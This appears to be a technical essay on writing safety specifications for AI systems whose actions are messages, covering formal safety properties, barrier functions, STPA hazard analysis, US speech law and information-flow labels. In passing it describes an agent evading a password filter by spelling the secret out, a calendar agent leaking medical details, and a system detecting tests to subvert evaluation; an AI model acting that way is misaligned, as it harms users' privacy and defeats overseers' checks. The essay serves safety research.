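# How a safety specification can define unsafe states for messages, publications and leaked secrets

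## Safety specifications for physical systems, and what changes when the action is a message

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which states or effects of a system are acceptable. Engineers write safety specifications for aircraft controllers, robots and cars, usually by defining an unsafe set, which contains the states the system must never enter, such as a temperature above some limit or a gap of zero to the car in front. With the specification and a mathematical description of how the system behaves, an engineer can try to prove that no sequence of events leads to an unsafe state. The proof covers every case the description allows, including cases nobody thought to test.

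The method is harder to apply to an informational action, which is an output whose main effects come from people or other systems reading it, copying it or acting on it. Examples include emails, public posts and leaked passwords, all of which AI systems can now produce. The same email text can be harmless in one inbox and do serious harm in another. A specification for such a system still has to define an unsafe set, and it is far from obvious which states belong in it. The physical theory is a good place to start because most of the trouble with messages arises when particular assumptions of that theory fail.

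### States, runs and safety properties

A state describes a system at one moment, in enough detail for the purpose at hand. A lift's state might consist of its floor, its speed and the position of its doors. A transition is a step from one state to the next, and a run is the whole sequence of states. The lift's unsafe set contains every state in which the lift is moving with its doors open, and the matching safety property requires that no run include such a state.

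The term comes from software. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. In the paper's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for $b$ of them, and a second process takes them out. The safety property is that the number $n$ in the buffer always satisfies $0 \le n \le b$. In the proof, the program starts in a legitimate state, and any step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state, so the program can never reach an illegitimate one. The content of the messages doesn't affect the proof, which would hold even if every message were a stolen password, because the state records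 only how many messages are in the buffer.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied an exact definition. They treat a run $\sigma$ as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state for ever) and a property $P$ as a set of runs. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta : \;\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

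This means that every run that violates the property has an initial segment after which no continuation $\beta$ can make the run satisfy the property. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls that segment a bad prefix. A violation therefore always happens at an identifiable point, and Alpern and Schneider call the bad event "irremediable".

If a lift moves for one second with its doors open, it can stop and close them, and its physical state is then as good as it was before. But the run still contains a forbidden moment, which nobody can repair. A machine that has entered an unsafe state can usually return to a safe one, and much of practical safety engineering relies on being able to repair the state even when the run has permanently violated the specification.

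Unlike a safety property, a liveness property such as "every request eventually gets an answer" has no bad prefix, because the answer might still arrive however long the wait has been. Similarly, if a rule says that the sender of a false statement must eventually correct it, a sender who has waited ten years has not yet broken it. Requiring the correction within a day turns the rule into a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule "a reviewer eventually approves the text, and nothing goes out before then" combines a ban on publishing before approval, which is a safety property, with a requirement that approval eventually happens, which is a liveness property.

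### Barrier functions and a braking car

Programs move in steps, whereas a car moves continuously, and control theorists have their own way of showing that a system stays out of trouble. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey it. The system obeys

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $x$ is the state and $u$ is the control input, for example the force on the brakes. A function $h$ marks out the safe set $\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$, and the system is safe if every run that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ stays there, a condition known as forward invariance. As early as the 1940s Nagumo had shown that, for a smooth $h$ whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, this holds exactly when $h$ is never decreasing there. The modern condition applies over the whole set. It requires of every state $x$ that

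$$\alpha(h(x)) + \sup_{u \in U} \dot{h}(x,u) \ge 0.$$

Here $\dot{h}(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the controller applies $u$ in state $x$, and $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. So in every state, some available input must keep $h$ from falling faster than a limit that tightens as the system nears the boundary. A controller keeps the system in the safe set if it always picks such an input and its choice varies smoothly enough with the state.

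Take a car travelling at $v = 20$ m/s towards a stationary obstacle $d$ metres ahead, with brakes that can slow it by at most $a = 5$ m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2a) = 400/10 = 40$ m, so a natural barrier function is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At $d = 50$ m the margin is 10 m. If $u$ is the car's acceleration (negative when it brakes), then $\dot{h} = -v(1 + u/a)$. Under full braking $\dot{h} = 0$, so the margin stays constant and the car stops 10 m short of the obstacle. If the car coasts, the margin shrinks by 20 m every second and reaches zero after half a second. With $\alpha(h) = h$ (per second), the condition becomes $u \le a(h/v - 1)$, which gives the following requirements at 20 m/s.

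| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Least braking that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | none; the car may coast |
| 50 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² (full braking) |
| 30 m | −10 m | 7.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

In the last row, the car at 30 m has not hit anything, but the state is already unsafe because even with the brakes fully on, the car reaches the obstacle at 10 m/s. The unsafe set therefore includes every state from which a collision is unavoidable, as well as collisions themselves. Ames and colleagues give a general method for finding this set. They start with the states that are acceptable in themselves (here $d \ge 0$) and choose a fixed evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking. They then define $h(x)$, which in this example is the lowest value $d$ reaches if the manoeuvre starts at $x$. Work on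 cruise control follows the same logic. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) includes in the safe set only states from which full deceleration still suffices, and *Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (2024) expresses the boundary as a minimum stopping distance.

Ames and colleagues also note that if noise or modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, a controller of this type drives it back. That requires a suitable input outside the set too, and the car at 30 m has none, because even full braking only keeps its margin at minus ten.

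Such a guarantee holds only for the system its equations describe, and those equations include the behaviour of other drivers. The barrier in *Optimal Control Barrier Functions* no longer guarantees safety if the front vehicle decelerates, which the paper treats as a modelling issue and not a defect of the barrier. The usual remedy is to assume the worst. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) calculates how far the gap can shrink if the lead car brakes with maximal force. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats sensor error similarly, keeping the same definition of safety while making barrier functions robust to an imprecisely known state. Assuming the worst is practical in these cases because the worst case is bounded. Even a drunk or malicious driver, for example, cannot stop the car in front faster than its brakes permit.

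### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this style of reasoning to AI systems in general, using three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

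In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set allows for nondeterministic models, which list what may happen without giving probabilities. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. If this value falls in a permissible range, the system counts as guaranteed safe. For the braking car, the equations of motion are the world model, "never hit the obstacle" is the specification, and the barrier argument serves as the verifier.

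Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not mean "safety" in the strict sense of Alpern and Schneider. Under their looser usage, a ceiling on the probability of harm can serve as a specification, even though no single run could violate it.

They also require the world model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible. A sound over-approximation allows at least everything the real system can do, and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a model that doesn't specify a system's exact temperature, only that it will stay below 50. This is vague, but a proof can rely on it as long as it is true. The post describes specification much as a control engineer would, as saying which parts of the state space are acceptable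 to enter in a given context.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust formalisation would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. For example, advice to take aspirin is sensible for one reader and dangerous for another with a bleeding disorder. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box. Harm is also a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree. An appendix to the paper proposes that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to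 a better one. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

In practice, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a proxy, a quantity that tracks harm but is easier to define and measure. They also raise an objection to this, Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy can track harm well in ordinary use and stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. For example, a filter that blocks any outgoing email containing a string in the format of a password would probably work well on ordinary mail. But a system trying to get a colleague logged in could satisfy the filter and still share the password, by spelling it out in words or sending a link to a file that contains it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification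 may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for systems that plan well.

Another of their options is a conservative predicate, one that is sufficient but not necessary for safety. Their example is a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. That could suit a system that only proves theorems, but not one that writes emails, because emails are meant to influence the people who read them.

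People disagree about how far this approach carries over to language. Under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted objects that the approach fits well-understood closed domains and excludes natural language, yet its advocates argue for its importance by pointing to general AI systems. A second commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Advocates usually answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least writes them down. That is a fair reply to a general sceptic, but it doesn't supply a model of human psychology. The original paper's examples partly support the critics. They include code translation, driving, household robots and the screening of DNA orders, and the one closest to a message is a medical agent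 that recommends treatments. The world model listed for that agent covers the human body and environmental factors, but not whether the patient understands the advice, follows it or passes it on.

### Three messages

Three invented messages make the difficulty concrete. In each case the sender is an AI system acting on someone's behalf.

Message A is an email from a company's AI assistant to an outside contractor the company has hired to repair a database. The email includes the database password. It has one recipient and reveals one secret, which the company can change at any time. The contractor may well be entitled to the password, in which case sending the email is ordinary work.

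Message B is a summary of an unpublished, hazardous laboratory protocol. Only a small group of people are supposed to see the protocol, but the system has had access to it and posts the summary on an open website. The protocol's technical details don't matter here, only that the full procedure could do serious damage if misused and that the summary brings some readers closer to having it by an unknown amount.

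Message C is a public post attacking a named software maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes enter a shared program. It urges readers to act. The post reveals no secret, and all its factual statements might be true. Any harm to the maintainer would come through what other people decide to do.

### Where the physical assumptions fail

The state of the braking car consists of two numbers that sensors can measure. With message A, the relevant state includes whether the contractor has read the email, who else can see the mailbox and what those people intend. With B, it includes what each reader already knew, because a summary that merely interests most people might give one reader the last piece of information they need. With C, it includes how angry the readers are. These beliefs, intentions and circumstances make up the reader state, which no instrument on the sender's side measures.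 The formula for $h$ is still well defined, but a controller cannot evaluate it. There is also no law of motion from which to derive $h$, so for text it would have to come from examples and human judgement. What an outsider can infer from a leak is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of possible runs rather than of a single run, because it depends on what they would have seen if the secret had been different.

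A model trained to predict how readers react would be of limited help, because it may not capture what a message causes. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, while a safety argument depends on how worsening visibility affects safety. Message C raises the same problem. A maintainer who has just turned down a popular change may receive hostile mail with or without the post, so a specification for the sender has to address the difference the post makes.

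Copies are a separate problem because reading an email doesn't remove it, whereas the consumer in Lamport's buffer removes a message by taking it, which reduces the count by one. Message A exists in the sender's outbox, on the recipient's mail server, and probably on a phone and in a backup or two, and each forwarded copy can be forwarded again. The barrier condition assumes a state with a fixed number of coordinates, but a model of a public post also needs coordinates for readers who were not part of the system when the post went up.

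Readers' responses are also hard to bound. A specification can assume the worst case for the lead car because brakes have a limit, but no comparable limit applies to what a stranger might do after reading message C. If the model allows every physically possible response, it will include violence after almost any message, and only a system that never writes to anybody will pass verification.

One approach, taken from road safety, is to assume that others follow rules. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, another forum post, defends a formal rulebook for driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The post argues that a car that follows the rulebook does not cause accidents, provided that its sensors work and others on the road obey the law. On this view, an agent acting among others is safe if its own behaviour does not cause harm, so a car rammed by a reckless driver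 has still driven safely. One commenter complained that the rulebook in effect assumes that pedestrians follow it too, which real pedestrians do not. Another commenter, Tom Dietterich, argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would need a perfect account of what the model leaves out. The post's author accepted this as a general claim but stood by the narrower claim about cars, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title.

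The causation standard is too lenient for messages. Every harm from message C depends on somebody else's decision, so its sender could claim to have caused none of it. The post gives an example close to message B: an AI that explained how to make a biological weapon would only have enabled the harm. The post acknowledges that such cases call for stronger guarantees than not causing harm.

A safety guarantee weakens as the period it covers gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, we should have confidence of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ in a proof that holds over $n$ steps. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001. A four-second braking stop that a controller checks ten times a second takes 40 steps, so the bound is about 0.96. A public post that stays up for three months, with one step per hour, takes about 2,160 steps,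 so the bound is about 0.12. Even this comparison favors the post, because it assumes that a model of readers is as reliable at each step as a model of brakes.

The main assumption in the physical case is that the controller can still act after things begin to go wrong. If the car does not brake gently at 50 m, it can still brake hard at 40 m. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on this assumption when it asks for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the main system to a safe state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which a capable controller runs freely as long as a simpler one could still recover the situation, and hands over about two steps before the simpler one would be unable to. For a message, let $K_t$ be the set of people who have had access to its contents by time $t$. Then $K_t \subseteq K_{t+1}$ whatever the sender does, because no later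 input removes anybody from the set. If the unsafe states are those in which $K_t$ contains somebody who should not be there, then the last recoverable state is the unsent draft. A monitor that watches for trouble after sending can report a violation but cannot reverse it. The two meanings of "irremediable" that differed for the lift therefore coincide for a message.

How much this matters depends on the message. The sender cannot make readers forget B after publishing it. Deleting C keeps new readers from seeing it but does not undo what earlier readers have already done, and an apology is another message with equally uncertain effects. With A, the company can change the password. The contractor still knows the old one, so $K_t$ is no smaller, but the old password no longer works. If the unsafe states are those in which an outsider knows the password, a misdirected copy of A puts the system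 in the unsafe set permanently once someone reads it. If they are those in which an intruder is inside the database, the company can still keep the system out of the unsafe set by changing the password before the first login.

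## Choosing where between message and harm the unsafe state begins

"An outsider knows the password" and "an intruder is inside the database" are two points on the same chain of events, and most harm done by messages follows a similar chain. The system composes a text, then releases it, making the information available to a recipient outside the system's control. A reader learns or comes to believe something new and acts on it, and the action harms somebody else. If the system drafts message A with the password in it and sends it to the wrong address, a stranger can read the email, log in and copy customers' records.

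Any rule about unsafe states has to start at one of these links. The rule is meant to protect the customers, so the last link comes closest to its purpose, but once they have suffered, it is too late for the sender to prevent the harm. At the early links the sender can see what is happening and prevent it, but most of what a rule starting there forbids would have done no harm.

Suppose a company's assistant drafts 600 emails containing a password in a year and sends 500 of them, 490 to contractors who are entitled to the password and 10 to wrong addresses. Strangers read 4 of those 10, and one stranger logs in and copies customer records. If the unsafe state is a password in a draft, the rule forbids 600 events to prevent one harm. If it is a password sent to anyone outside the company, the rule forbids 500. Limiting it to passwords sent to people who are not entitled to them leaves 10, nine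 of which would have caused no harm. Starting when a stranger reads the password leaves 4, and starting at the login leaves only the harmful one. However, the company can count the drafts, the outgoing emails and, if it keeps a list of who is entitled to the password, the wrongly addressed emails before any are sent. It will probably never find out about the 4, since strangers who read a misdirected email and delete it rarely report it.

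### Hazards at the edge of the system's control

Engineers who build chemical plants and nuclear reactors have a similar problem, because whether a leak kills anyone depends on the weather. They usually define the unsafe state as the leak itself. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) makes this a general rule. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a complex system can become dangerous even when none of its parts has failed. It first separates losses from hazards. A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged reputation or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough.

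In the handbook's nuclear example, a loss of life could depend on a release of radioactive material, how near a city is and the direction of the wind. The engineers can control the release, but not the wind and perhaps not the city's location. So the release is the hazard, even when the wind blows away from the city. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts that designers have some control over, and describing hazards only in terms of what is inside it.

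The handbook puts all this in words, but it is easy to write in symbols. Let $s$ be the state of the system, let $e$ be the conditions outside it, and let $E$ be the set of outside conditions that the author is prepared to consider. The unsafe set is then

$$U_E = \{\, s : \text{there is some } e \in E \text{ for which } (s,e) \text{ leads to a loss} \,\}.$$

For an email, $s$ covers the text and the address it went to, and $e$ covers everything about the reader. The specification's author no longer has to predict what the actual reader will do, and only has to claim that $E$ contains some reader who would misuse the text. Hardly anyone would dispute that claim for a password sent to a stranger.

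The same feature causes the false alarms. Adding conditions to $E$ can only make $U_E$ larger, so the author's idea of the worst case determines how much harmless mail the rule stops. If the worst case is a stranger who tries out passwords, only the 10 misdirected emails are hazards, but all 500 emails are hazards if it also includes an intruder who has already broken into a contractor's mailbox.

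Taken to the extreme, this would make every message a hazard. Leveson and Thomas prevent that by also requiring a hazard to be a state the designers never want the system to enter, which excludes states the system needs to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash in bad enough conditions, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft are built to fly. Similarly, "an email has gone out" is not a hazard for an email assistant, but "a password has gone to somebody not entitled to it" is, because the assistant never needs to do that.

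The criterion is less helpful for message C, the post attacking a software maintainer. Any system that publishes opinions will often have criticism of a named person online, so the presence of such criticism can't be the hazard. The hazard needs a narrower description, which the method doesn't supply. It can't be "the post is unsafe for its target" either, because Leveson and Thomas rule out the word "unsafe" inside a hazard as circular.

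The author inverts the hazard to get a constraint, which here is that the assistant must not send a password to anybody who is not entitled to it. The handbook also allows constraints of the form "if the hazard occurs, then do this to limit the loss". For message A, a constraint of this kind might be that the company must detect a misdirected password and change it in time. An author can therefore start the unsafe set at release and still write requirements for the links after it.

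An engineer can make parts of the procedure fully formal. *FSTPA-I* presents a framework in which the engineer lists the system's state variables, the timing of its control actions and the safety constraints. The framework only handles variables with a finite number of discrete values. A reader's anger is hard to represent this way, but the release of a message is easy, because an email has either gone out or not and a recipient is either on a list or not.

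### STPA applied to AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains the application closest to the three messages. Its example is an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the details of the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. This happens without an attacker and with every tool working as intended.

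Doshi and colleagues first list everyone affected, then what each of them values, and then the loss that corresponds to each value. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. They then write a requirement in ordinary language that notification emails contain only essential details unless the user authorises more. A language model might interpret that in various ways, so they replace it with a rule that a program can check. All details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, information derived from private information is at least as private, and no call to the email tool may contain anything private from the recipient. So the unsafe state begins at the call that sends the email, and the rule does not mention what the user's colleagues would think of the user.

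They tested the idea in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every run of a model up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules it found none, but it still found runs in which the agent rescheduled an event and told the participants. They tested only a small model of an agent, and left building the software that would intercept a real agent's calls to future work.

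Doshi and colleagues accept that their guarantee makes the agent somewhat less useful. The strictest policy they mention forbids the agent from sending any email after it has listed the user's events, which would make it much less useful as a secretary. Looser versions hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or ask the user to confirm. Even the basic rule will block harmless messages, because it protects a trip to the dentist as strictly as the appointment in the example. Their analysis also counts a delayed email as a loss, since people invited to a meeting value prompt notice, and a second rule requires the agent to email every attendee after each change. An author who works this way has to decide how many late notices to accept in order to prevent one leak.

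The example also shows that whether a leak counts as a release depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) treats an entire AI company as the system and places the internet outside it. One of its hazards is that an AI agent "transmits sensitive data to external entities", and the constraint is that the agent must not do so. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) also puts the boundary at the edge of the organisation when it analyses a developer that uses coding agents internally. That boundary makes sense for stolen code, but under it the calendar agent's leak would not count as a release, because the email went from one employee to others. The boundary probably has to be drawn around the people entitled to the information, which might be a whole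 team for a database password and a single person for a medical appointment.

A stranger who learns the password has not yet hurt anybody, but once colleagues learn about the user's treatment from the appointment, the user has already lost something, even if none of them acts on it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, define losses as outcomes in the real world and hazards as states inside the system. They describe a similar disagreement about losing control of an AI system. Some people consider it a harm in itself, and others consider it a dangerous state that may lead to one. A leak can be either, depending on the secret. A specification that counts a leak as harmful only once the reader acts on it will miss every case in which other people's knowing is itself the harm.

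The analysis also depends on whose losses it counts. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's point of view and treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder, because combining the two would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, since what the developer experiences as stolen intellectual property might mean uncontrolled proliferation for everyone else. The same problem arises with Message B. For the company whose system posts the summary of the laboratory protocol, the loss might be embarrassment and a fine, and an analysis confined to the company would rank the loss on that basis.

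Carlucci and colleagues also point out that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same material. They think the method opens such judgements to audit but doesn't remove them. They found that a monitoring system with a 30-minute delay may be too slow for the speed at which agents act. Half an hour might be soon enough to undo a bad code change, but not to stop an email.

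### The links that US law uses

American law has had to decide when speech becomes unlawful, and it has settled on different links for different kinds of speech.

For secrets, the unsafe state usually begins at release. Section 798 of Title 18 of the US Code, in the text published by GovInfo, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully communicate certain classified information, such as information about codes and ciphers, to an unauthorised person, make it available to one, or publish it. On that wording, the offence is complete even if the recipient never reads the information, although a separate clause covers using it against the interests of the United States. The federal health-privacy rules, as reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, similarly define disclosure to include the "provision of access to" information outside the entity holding it, so leaving a file open to outsiders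 is enough.

A defamation claim also requires a communicated statement, but courts then consider how readers would understand it and whether it damaged anyone. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows how much these questions can matter. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several failed attempts, the chatbot invented a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The summary was false, named a real person and had reached a reader.

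Walters lost anyway. Georgia law required him to show that the statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about him, as Loeb & Loeb explain in *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood it that way, given the warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also found that Riehl himself had not believed the statement (Haynes Boone, *Defamation in the AI Age*). Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. In the chain from message to harm, the text reached release but no later stage. The same output shown to a more trusting reader might have led to a different ruling. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Walters's case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance for others.

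Walters argued, among other things, that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes make things up. The court replied that on this theory no developer could operate a language model, however much care it took. The same objection applies to a specification whose worst case is too broad.

Courts judge incitement by what the audience is likely to do, so a speaker can be punished before any listener has broken the law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a filmed rally. Ohio had convicted him under a statute against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, and the Court objected that the statute covered mere advocacy as well as incitement. Under the opinion's test, reproduced by FindLaw, a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is "directed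 to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Viktoria Stojceski's essay on the doctrine summarizes the elements as intent, imminence and likelihood.

This is perhaps the most useful of the legal models for a specification, because it applies at the moment of release and still takes account of the reader's later actions. But Stojceski notes that the Court has never set out a consistent framework for deciding when speech crosses the line, and a verifier would need numerical thresholds for "likely" and "imminent". The test also doesn't account for the severity of the harm. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action* remarks, one might expect the Court to treat a call to walk on the grass differently from a call for bombings. An earlier test did include severity, by weighing the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability",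 against the restriction on speech. Under that test, the state may restrict speech when $p\,g > c$, where $p$ is the probability of the evil, $g$ is its gravity and $c$ is the harm done by the restriction.

Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result in *Brandenburg*, distrusted the older tests because the forecasts made under them had been so poor. In the cases he reviewed, the threats were "often loud but always puny", yet nervous judges had taken them seriously. Requiring imminence helps because it is easier to predict what a crowd will do in the next hour than what readers will do over the next year. However, the test then misses a post that influences its readers slowly.

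A specification cannot copy these rules directly, because courts work after the event. The Georgia court knew what Riehl had believed because he testified about it, whereas a system that relied on his disbelief would have had to know about it before producing the text. Intent is also hard to use, because a system's behaviour in tests may not reveal it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing cannot easily rule out that a system has detected the test environment and is acting to subvert the evaluation. The last link is harder still to specify, because it requires formal definitions of harm and causation. However, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications together, so one rule can start at release for passwords and another at the reader's likely actions for calls to action. The table compares the options.

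| The unsafe state begins when… | Can anyone observe it? | Can anyone still stop the harm? | What model of people does it need? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the system has composed the text | Yes, in the system's own files | Yes, by deleting the draft | None | Harm that depends on who receives an ordinary-looking text |
| the system has released the text | Yes, at the send command | Fully before sending; afterwards only in some cases, such as a changed password | Who is entitled to what | Harm from releases that the rule permits |
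| a reader knows or believes something new | Rarely, unless the reader reports it | Sometimes, if the reader has not yet acted | What readers already know and what they will believe | Harm done by software that acts on the text with no reader involved |
| a reader acts | Sometimes, for example in login records | Sometimes, usually by somebody other than the sender | What readers want and are able to do | Harm that consists in somebody knowing |
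| others suffer harm | Often, but late and with the cause in dispute | No, although compensation may be possible | A causal account of the whole chain | Near misses, and harm that nobody traces to the message |

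## Marking a release by its label and its audience

A specification whose unsafe state begins at release only has to define who is entitled to which information. The simplest way is to give every item of information a label and every recipient a clearance. The state becomes unsafe once an item reaches someone whose clearance does not cover its label.

### Labels that combine

Two researchers at MITRE, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, turned this idea into rules for computers in 1973. Under these rules, as described in lecture notes from Williams College (2023), a user or program at one security level may not read anything at a higher level and may not write to anything at a lower one. The second rule stops a program that has read a secret file from copying it into a public one. It also stops the program from writing harmless text there, because the rule depends only on the security levels.

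Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave such rules a general form. She writes $A \to B$ if information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$, and $A \oplus B$ for the class of anything computed from an item in $A$ and an item in $B$. Let $\ell(a)$ be the class of item $a$. If a program computes a value from $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and puts it into $b$, security requires

$$\ell(a_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \ell(a_n) \to \ell(b).$$

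Denning argues that any sensible set of classes forms a lattice, in which every two classes have a lowest class that both may flow into. She reasons that the rules for moving information must be consistent. If a password may move from a vault to a support ticket, and from the ticket to an email, then banning a direct move from the vault to the email would achieve nothing, since anyone could send it through the ticket. A sequence of steps is therefore secure whenever each step is, so a program can check one step at a time.

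The classes can be sets of readers instead of levels like "secret". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, which suits email, and labels each item $i$ with the set $\rho(i)$ of people allowed to read it. Text that draws on items $i$ and $j$ gets the label $\rho(i) \cap \rho(j)$, because only people allowed to read both sources may read the result. The system may send $i$ to a group of recipients $D$ only if $D \subseteq \rho(i)$.

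For message A, suppose the database password has the label {administrator, contractor}. The assistant may email it to the contractor but to no other outsider. If the assistant adds a customer list labelled {administrator, sales manager}, the label of the whole email shrinks to {administrator}, and the assistant may no longer send it to the contractor.

For message B, suppose the laboratory protocol's label allows only twelve named people to read it. The summary inherits that label because it draws on the protocol, and anyone can read an open website, so the rule blocks the post. Nobody has to estimate how much the summary would help a malicious reader. But the rule would also block a post saying only that the protocol exists, if the system wrote the post after reading the file.

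### Keeping a record of releases

An unsafe set contains present states, whereas "has a stranger ever received the password?" is a question about the past. An assistant's outbox can look the same today whether or not a misdirected email left it last week. The way around this is to make the history part of the state. Let $W_t$ be a record of every release up to time $t$, in which the entry $(i, r, s)$ means that the system released item $i$ to recipient $r$ at time $s$. Sending adds entries, and nothing removes them. If $\rho_s(i)$ is the set of people entitled to $i$ at time $s$, the unsafe set is

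$$U = \{\, W : \text{some } (i,r,s) \in W \text{ has } r \notin \rho_s(i) \,\}.$$

"Never enter $U$" is now a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense, and the proof is as short as Lamport's proof about the buffer. The record starts empty, and an empty record is outside $U$. If the assistant sends an item only when every recipient is entitled to it, each new entry is legitimate and the record stays outside $U$. The proof assumes that the labels are right, that every outgoing channel goes through the check, and that each address belongs to the person it names. It needs no assumptions about readers' psychology.

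The times in the record matter when entitlements change. Suppose the contractor finishes the job and the company removes him from the password's label. If the unsafe set used current entitlements, the state would become unsafe at that moment, even though nobody had just sent anything and no check on sending could have prevented it. If the set uses the entitlements at the recorded time instead, the earlier email remains legitimate.

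This definition has no gradual margin. If $h(W)$ is minus the number of illegitimate entries in the record, then $h$ is 0 in every safe state and −1 after the first leak. An assistant about to email a password to a stranger has the same $h$ as one that holds no secrets. Unlike the braking car, it gets no warning from a shrinking margin, so the check has to come before sending.

A check made before sending can still miss a leak if it uses the agent's label from before the call. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address in a single call. A monitor that checks the agent's label before the call lets it through, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential. Their system instead works out the label the agent would have after the call and checks the recipients against it. It also keeps a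 log that only grows. They prove that if a rule requires that an event has not happened, and it has, no further action by the agent can repair the violation. The agent can then proceed only with an exemption from an authority that the system's operators set up in advance.

### Staged release and embargo

An author can regain some margin by widening the audience in steps. Suppose the owners of the protocol in message B want to publish the summary eventually, and their specification allows at most 50 people to receive it before a safety review ends. The margin after $n$ people have received it is $h = 50 - n$. A discrete counterpart of the braking condition might be that no single release may use more than half the remaining margin, which would rule out a public post at every stage. After five reviewers receive the summary, the margin is 45 and the next release can reach at most 22 people.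 If it reaches 20, the margin falls to 25 and the following release can reach at most 12.

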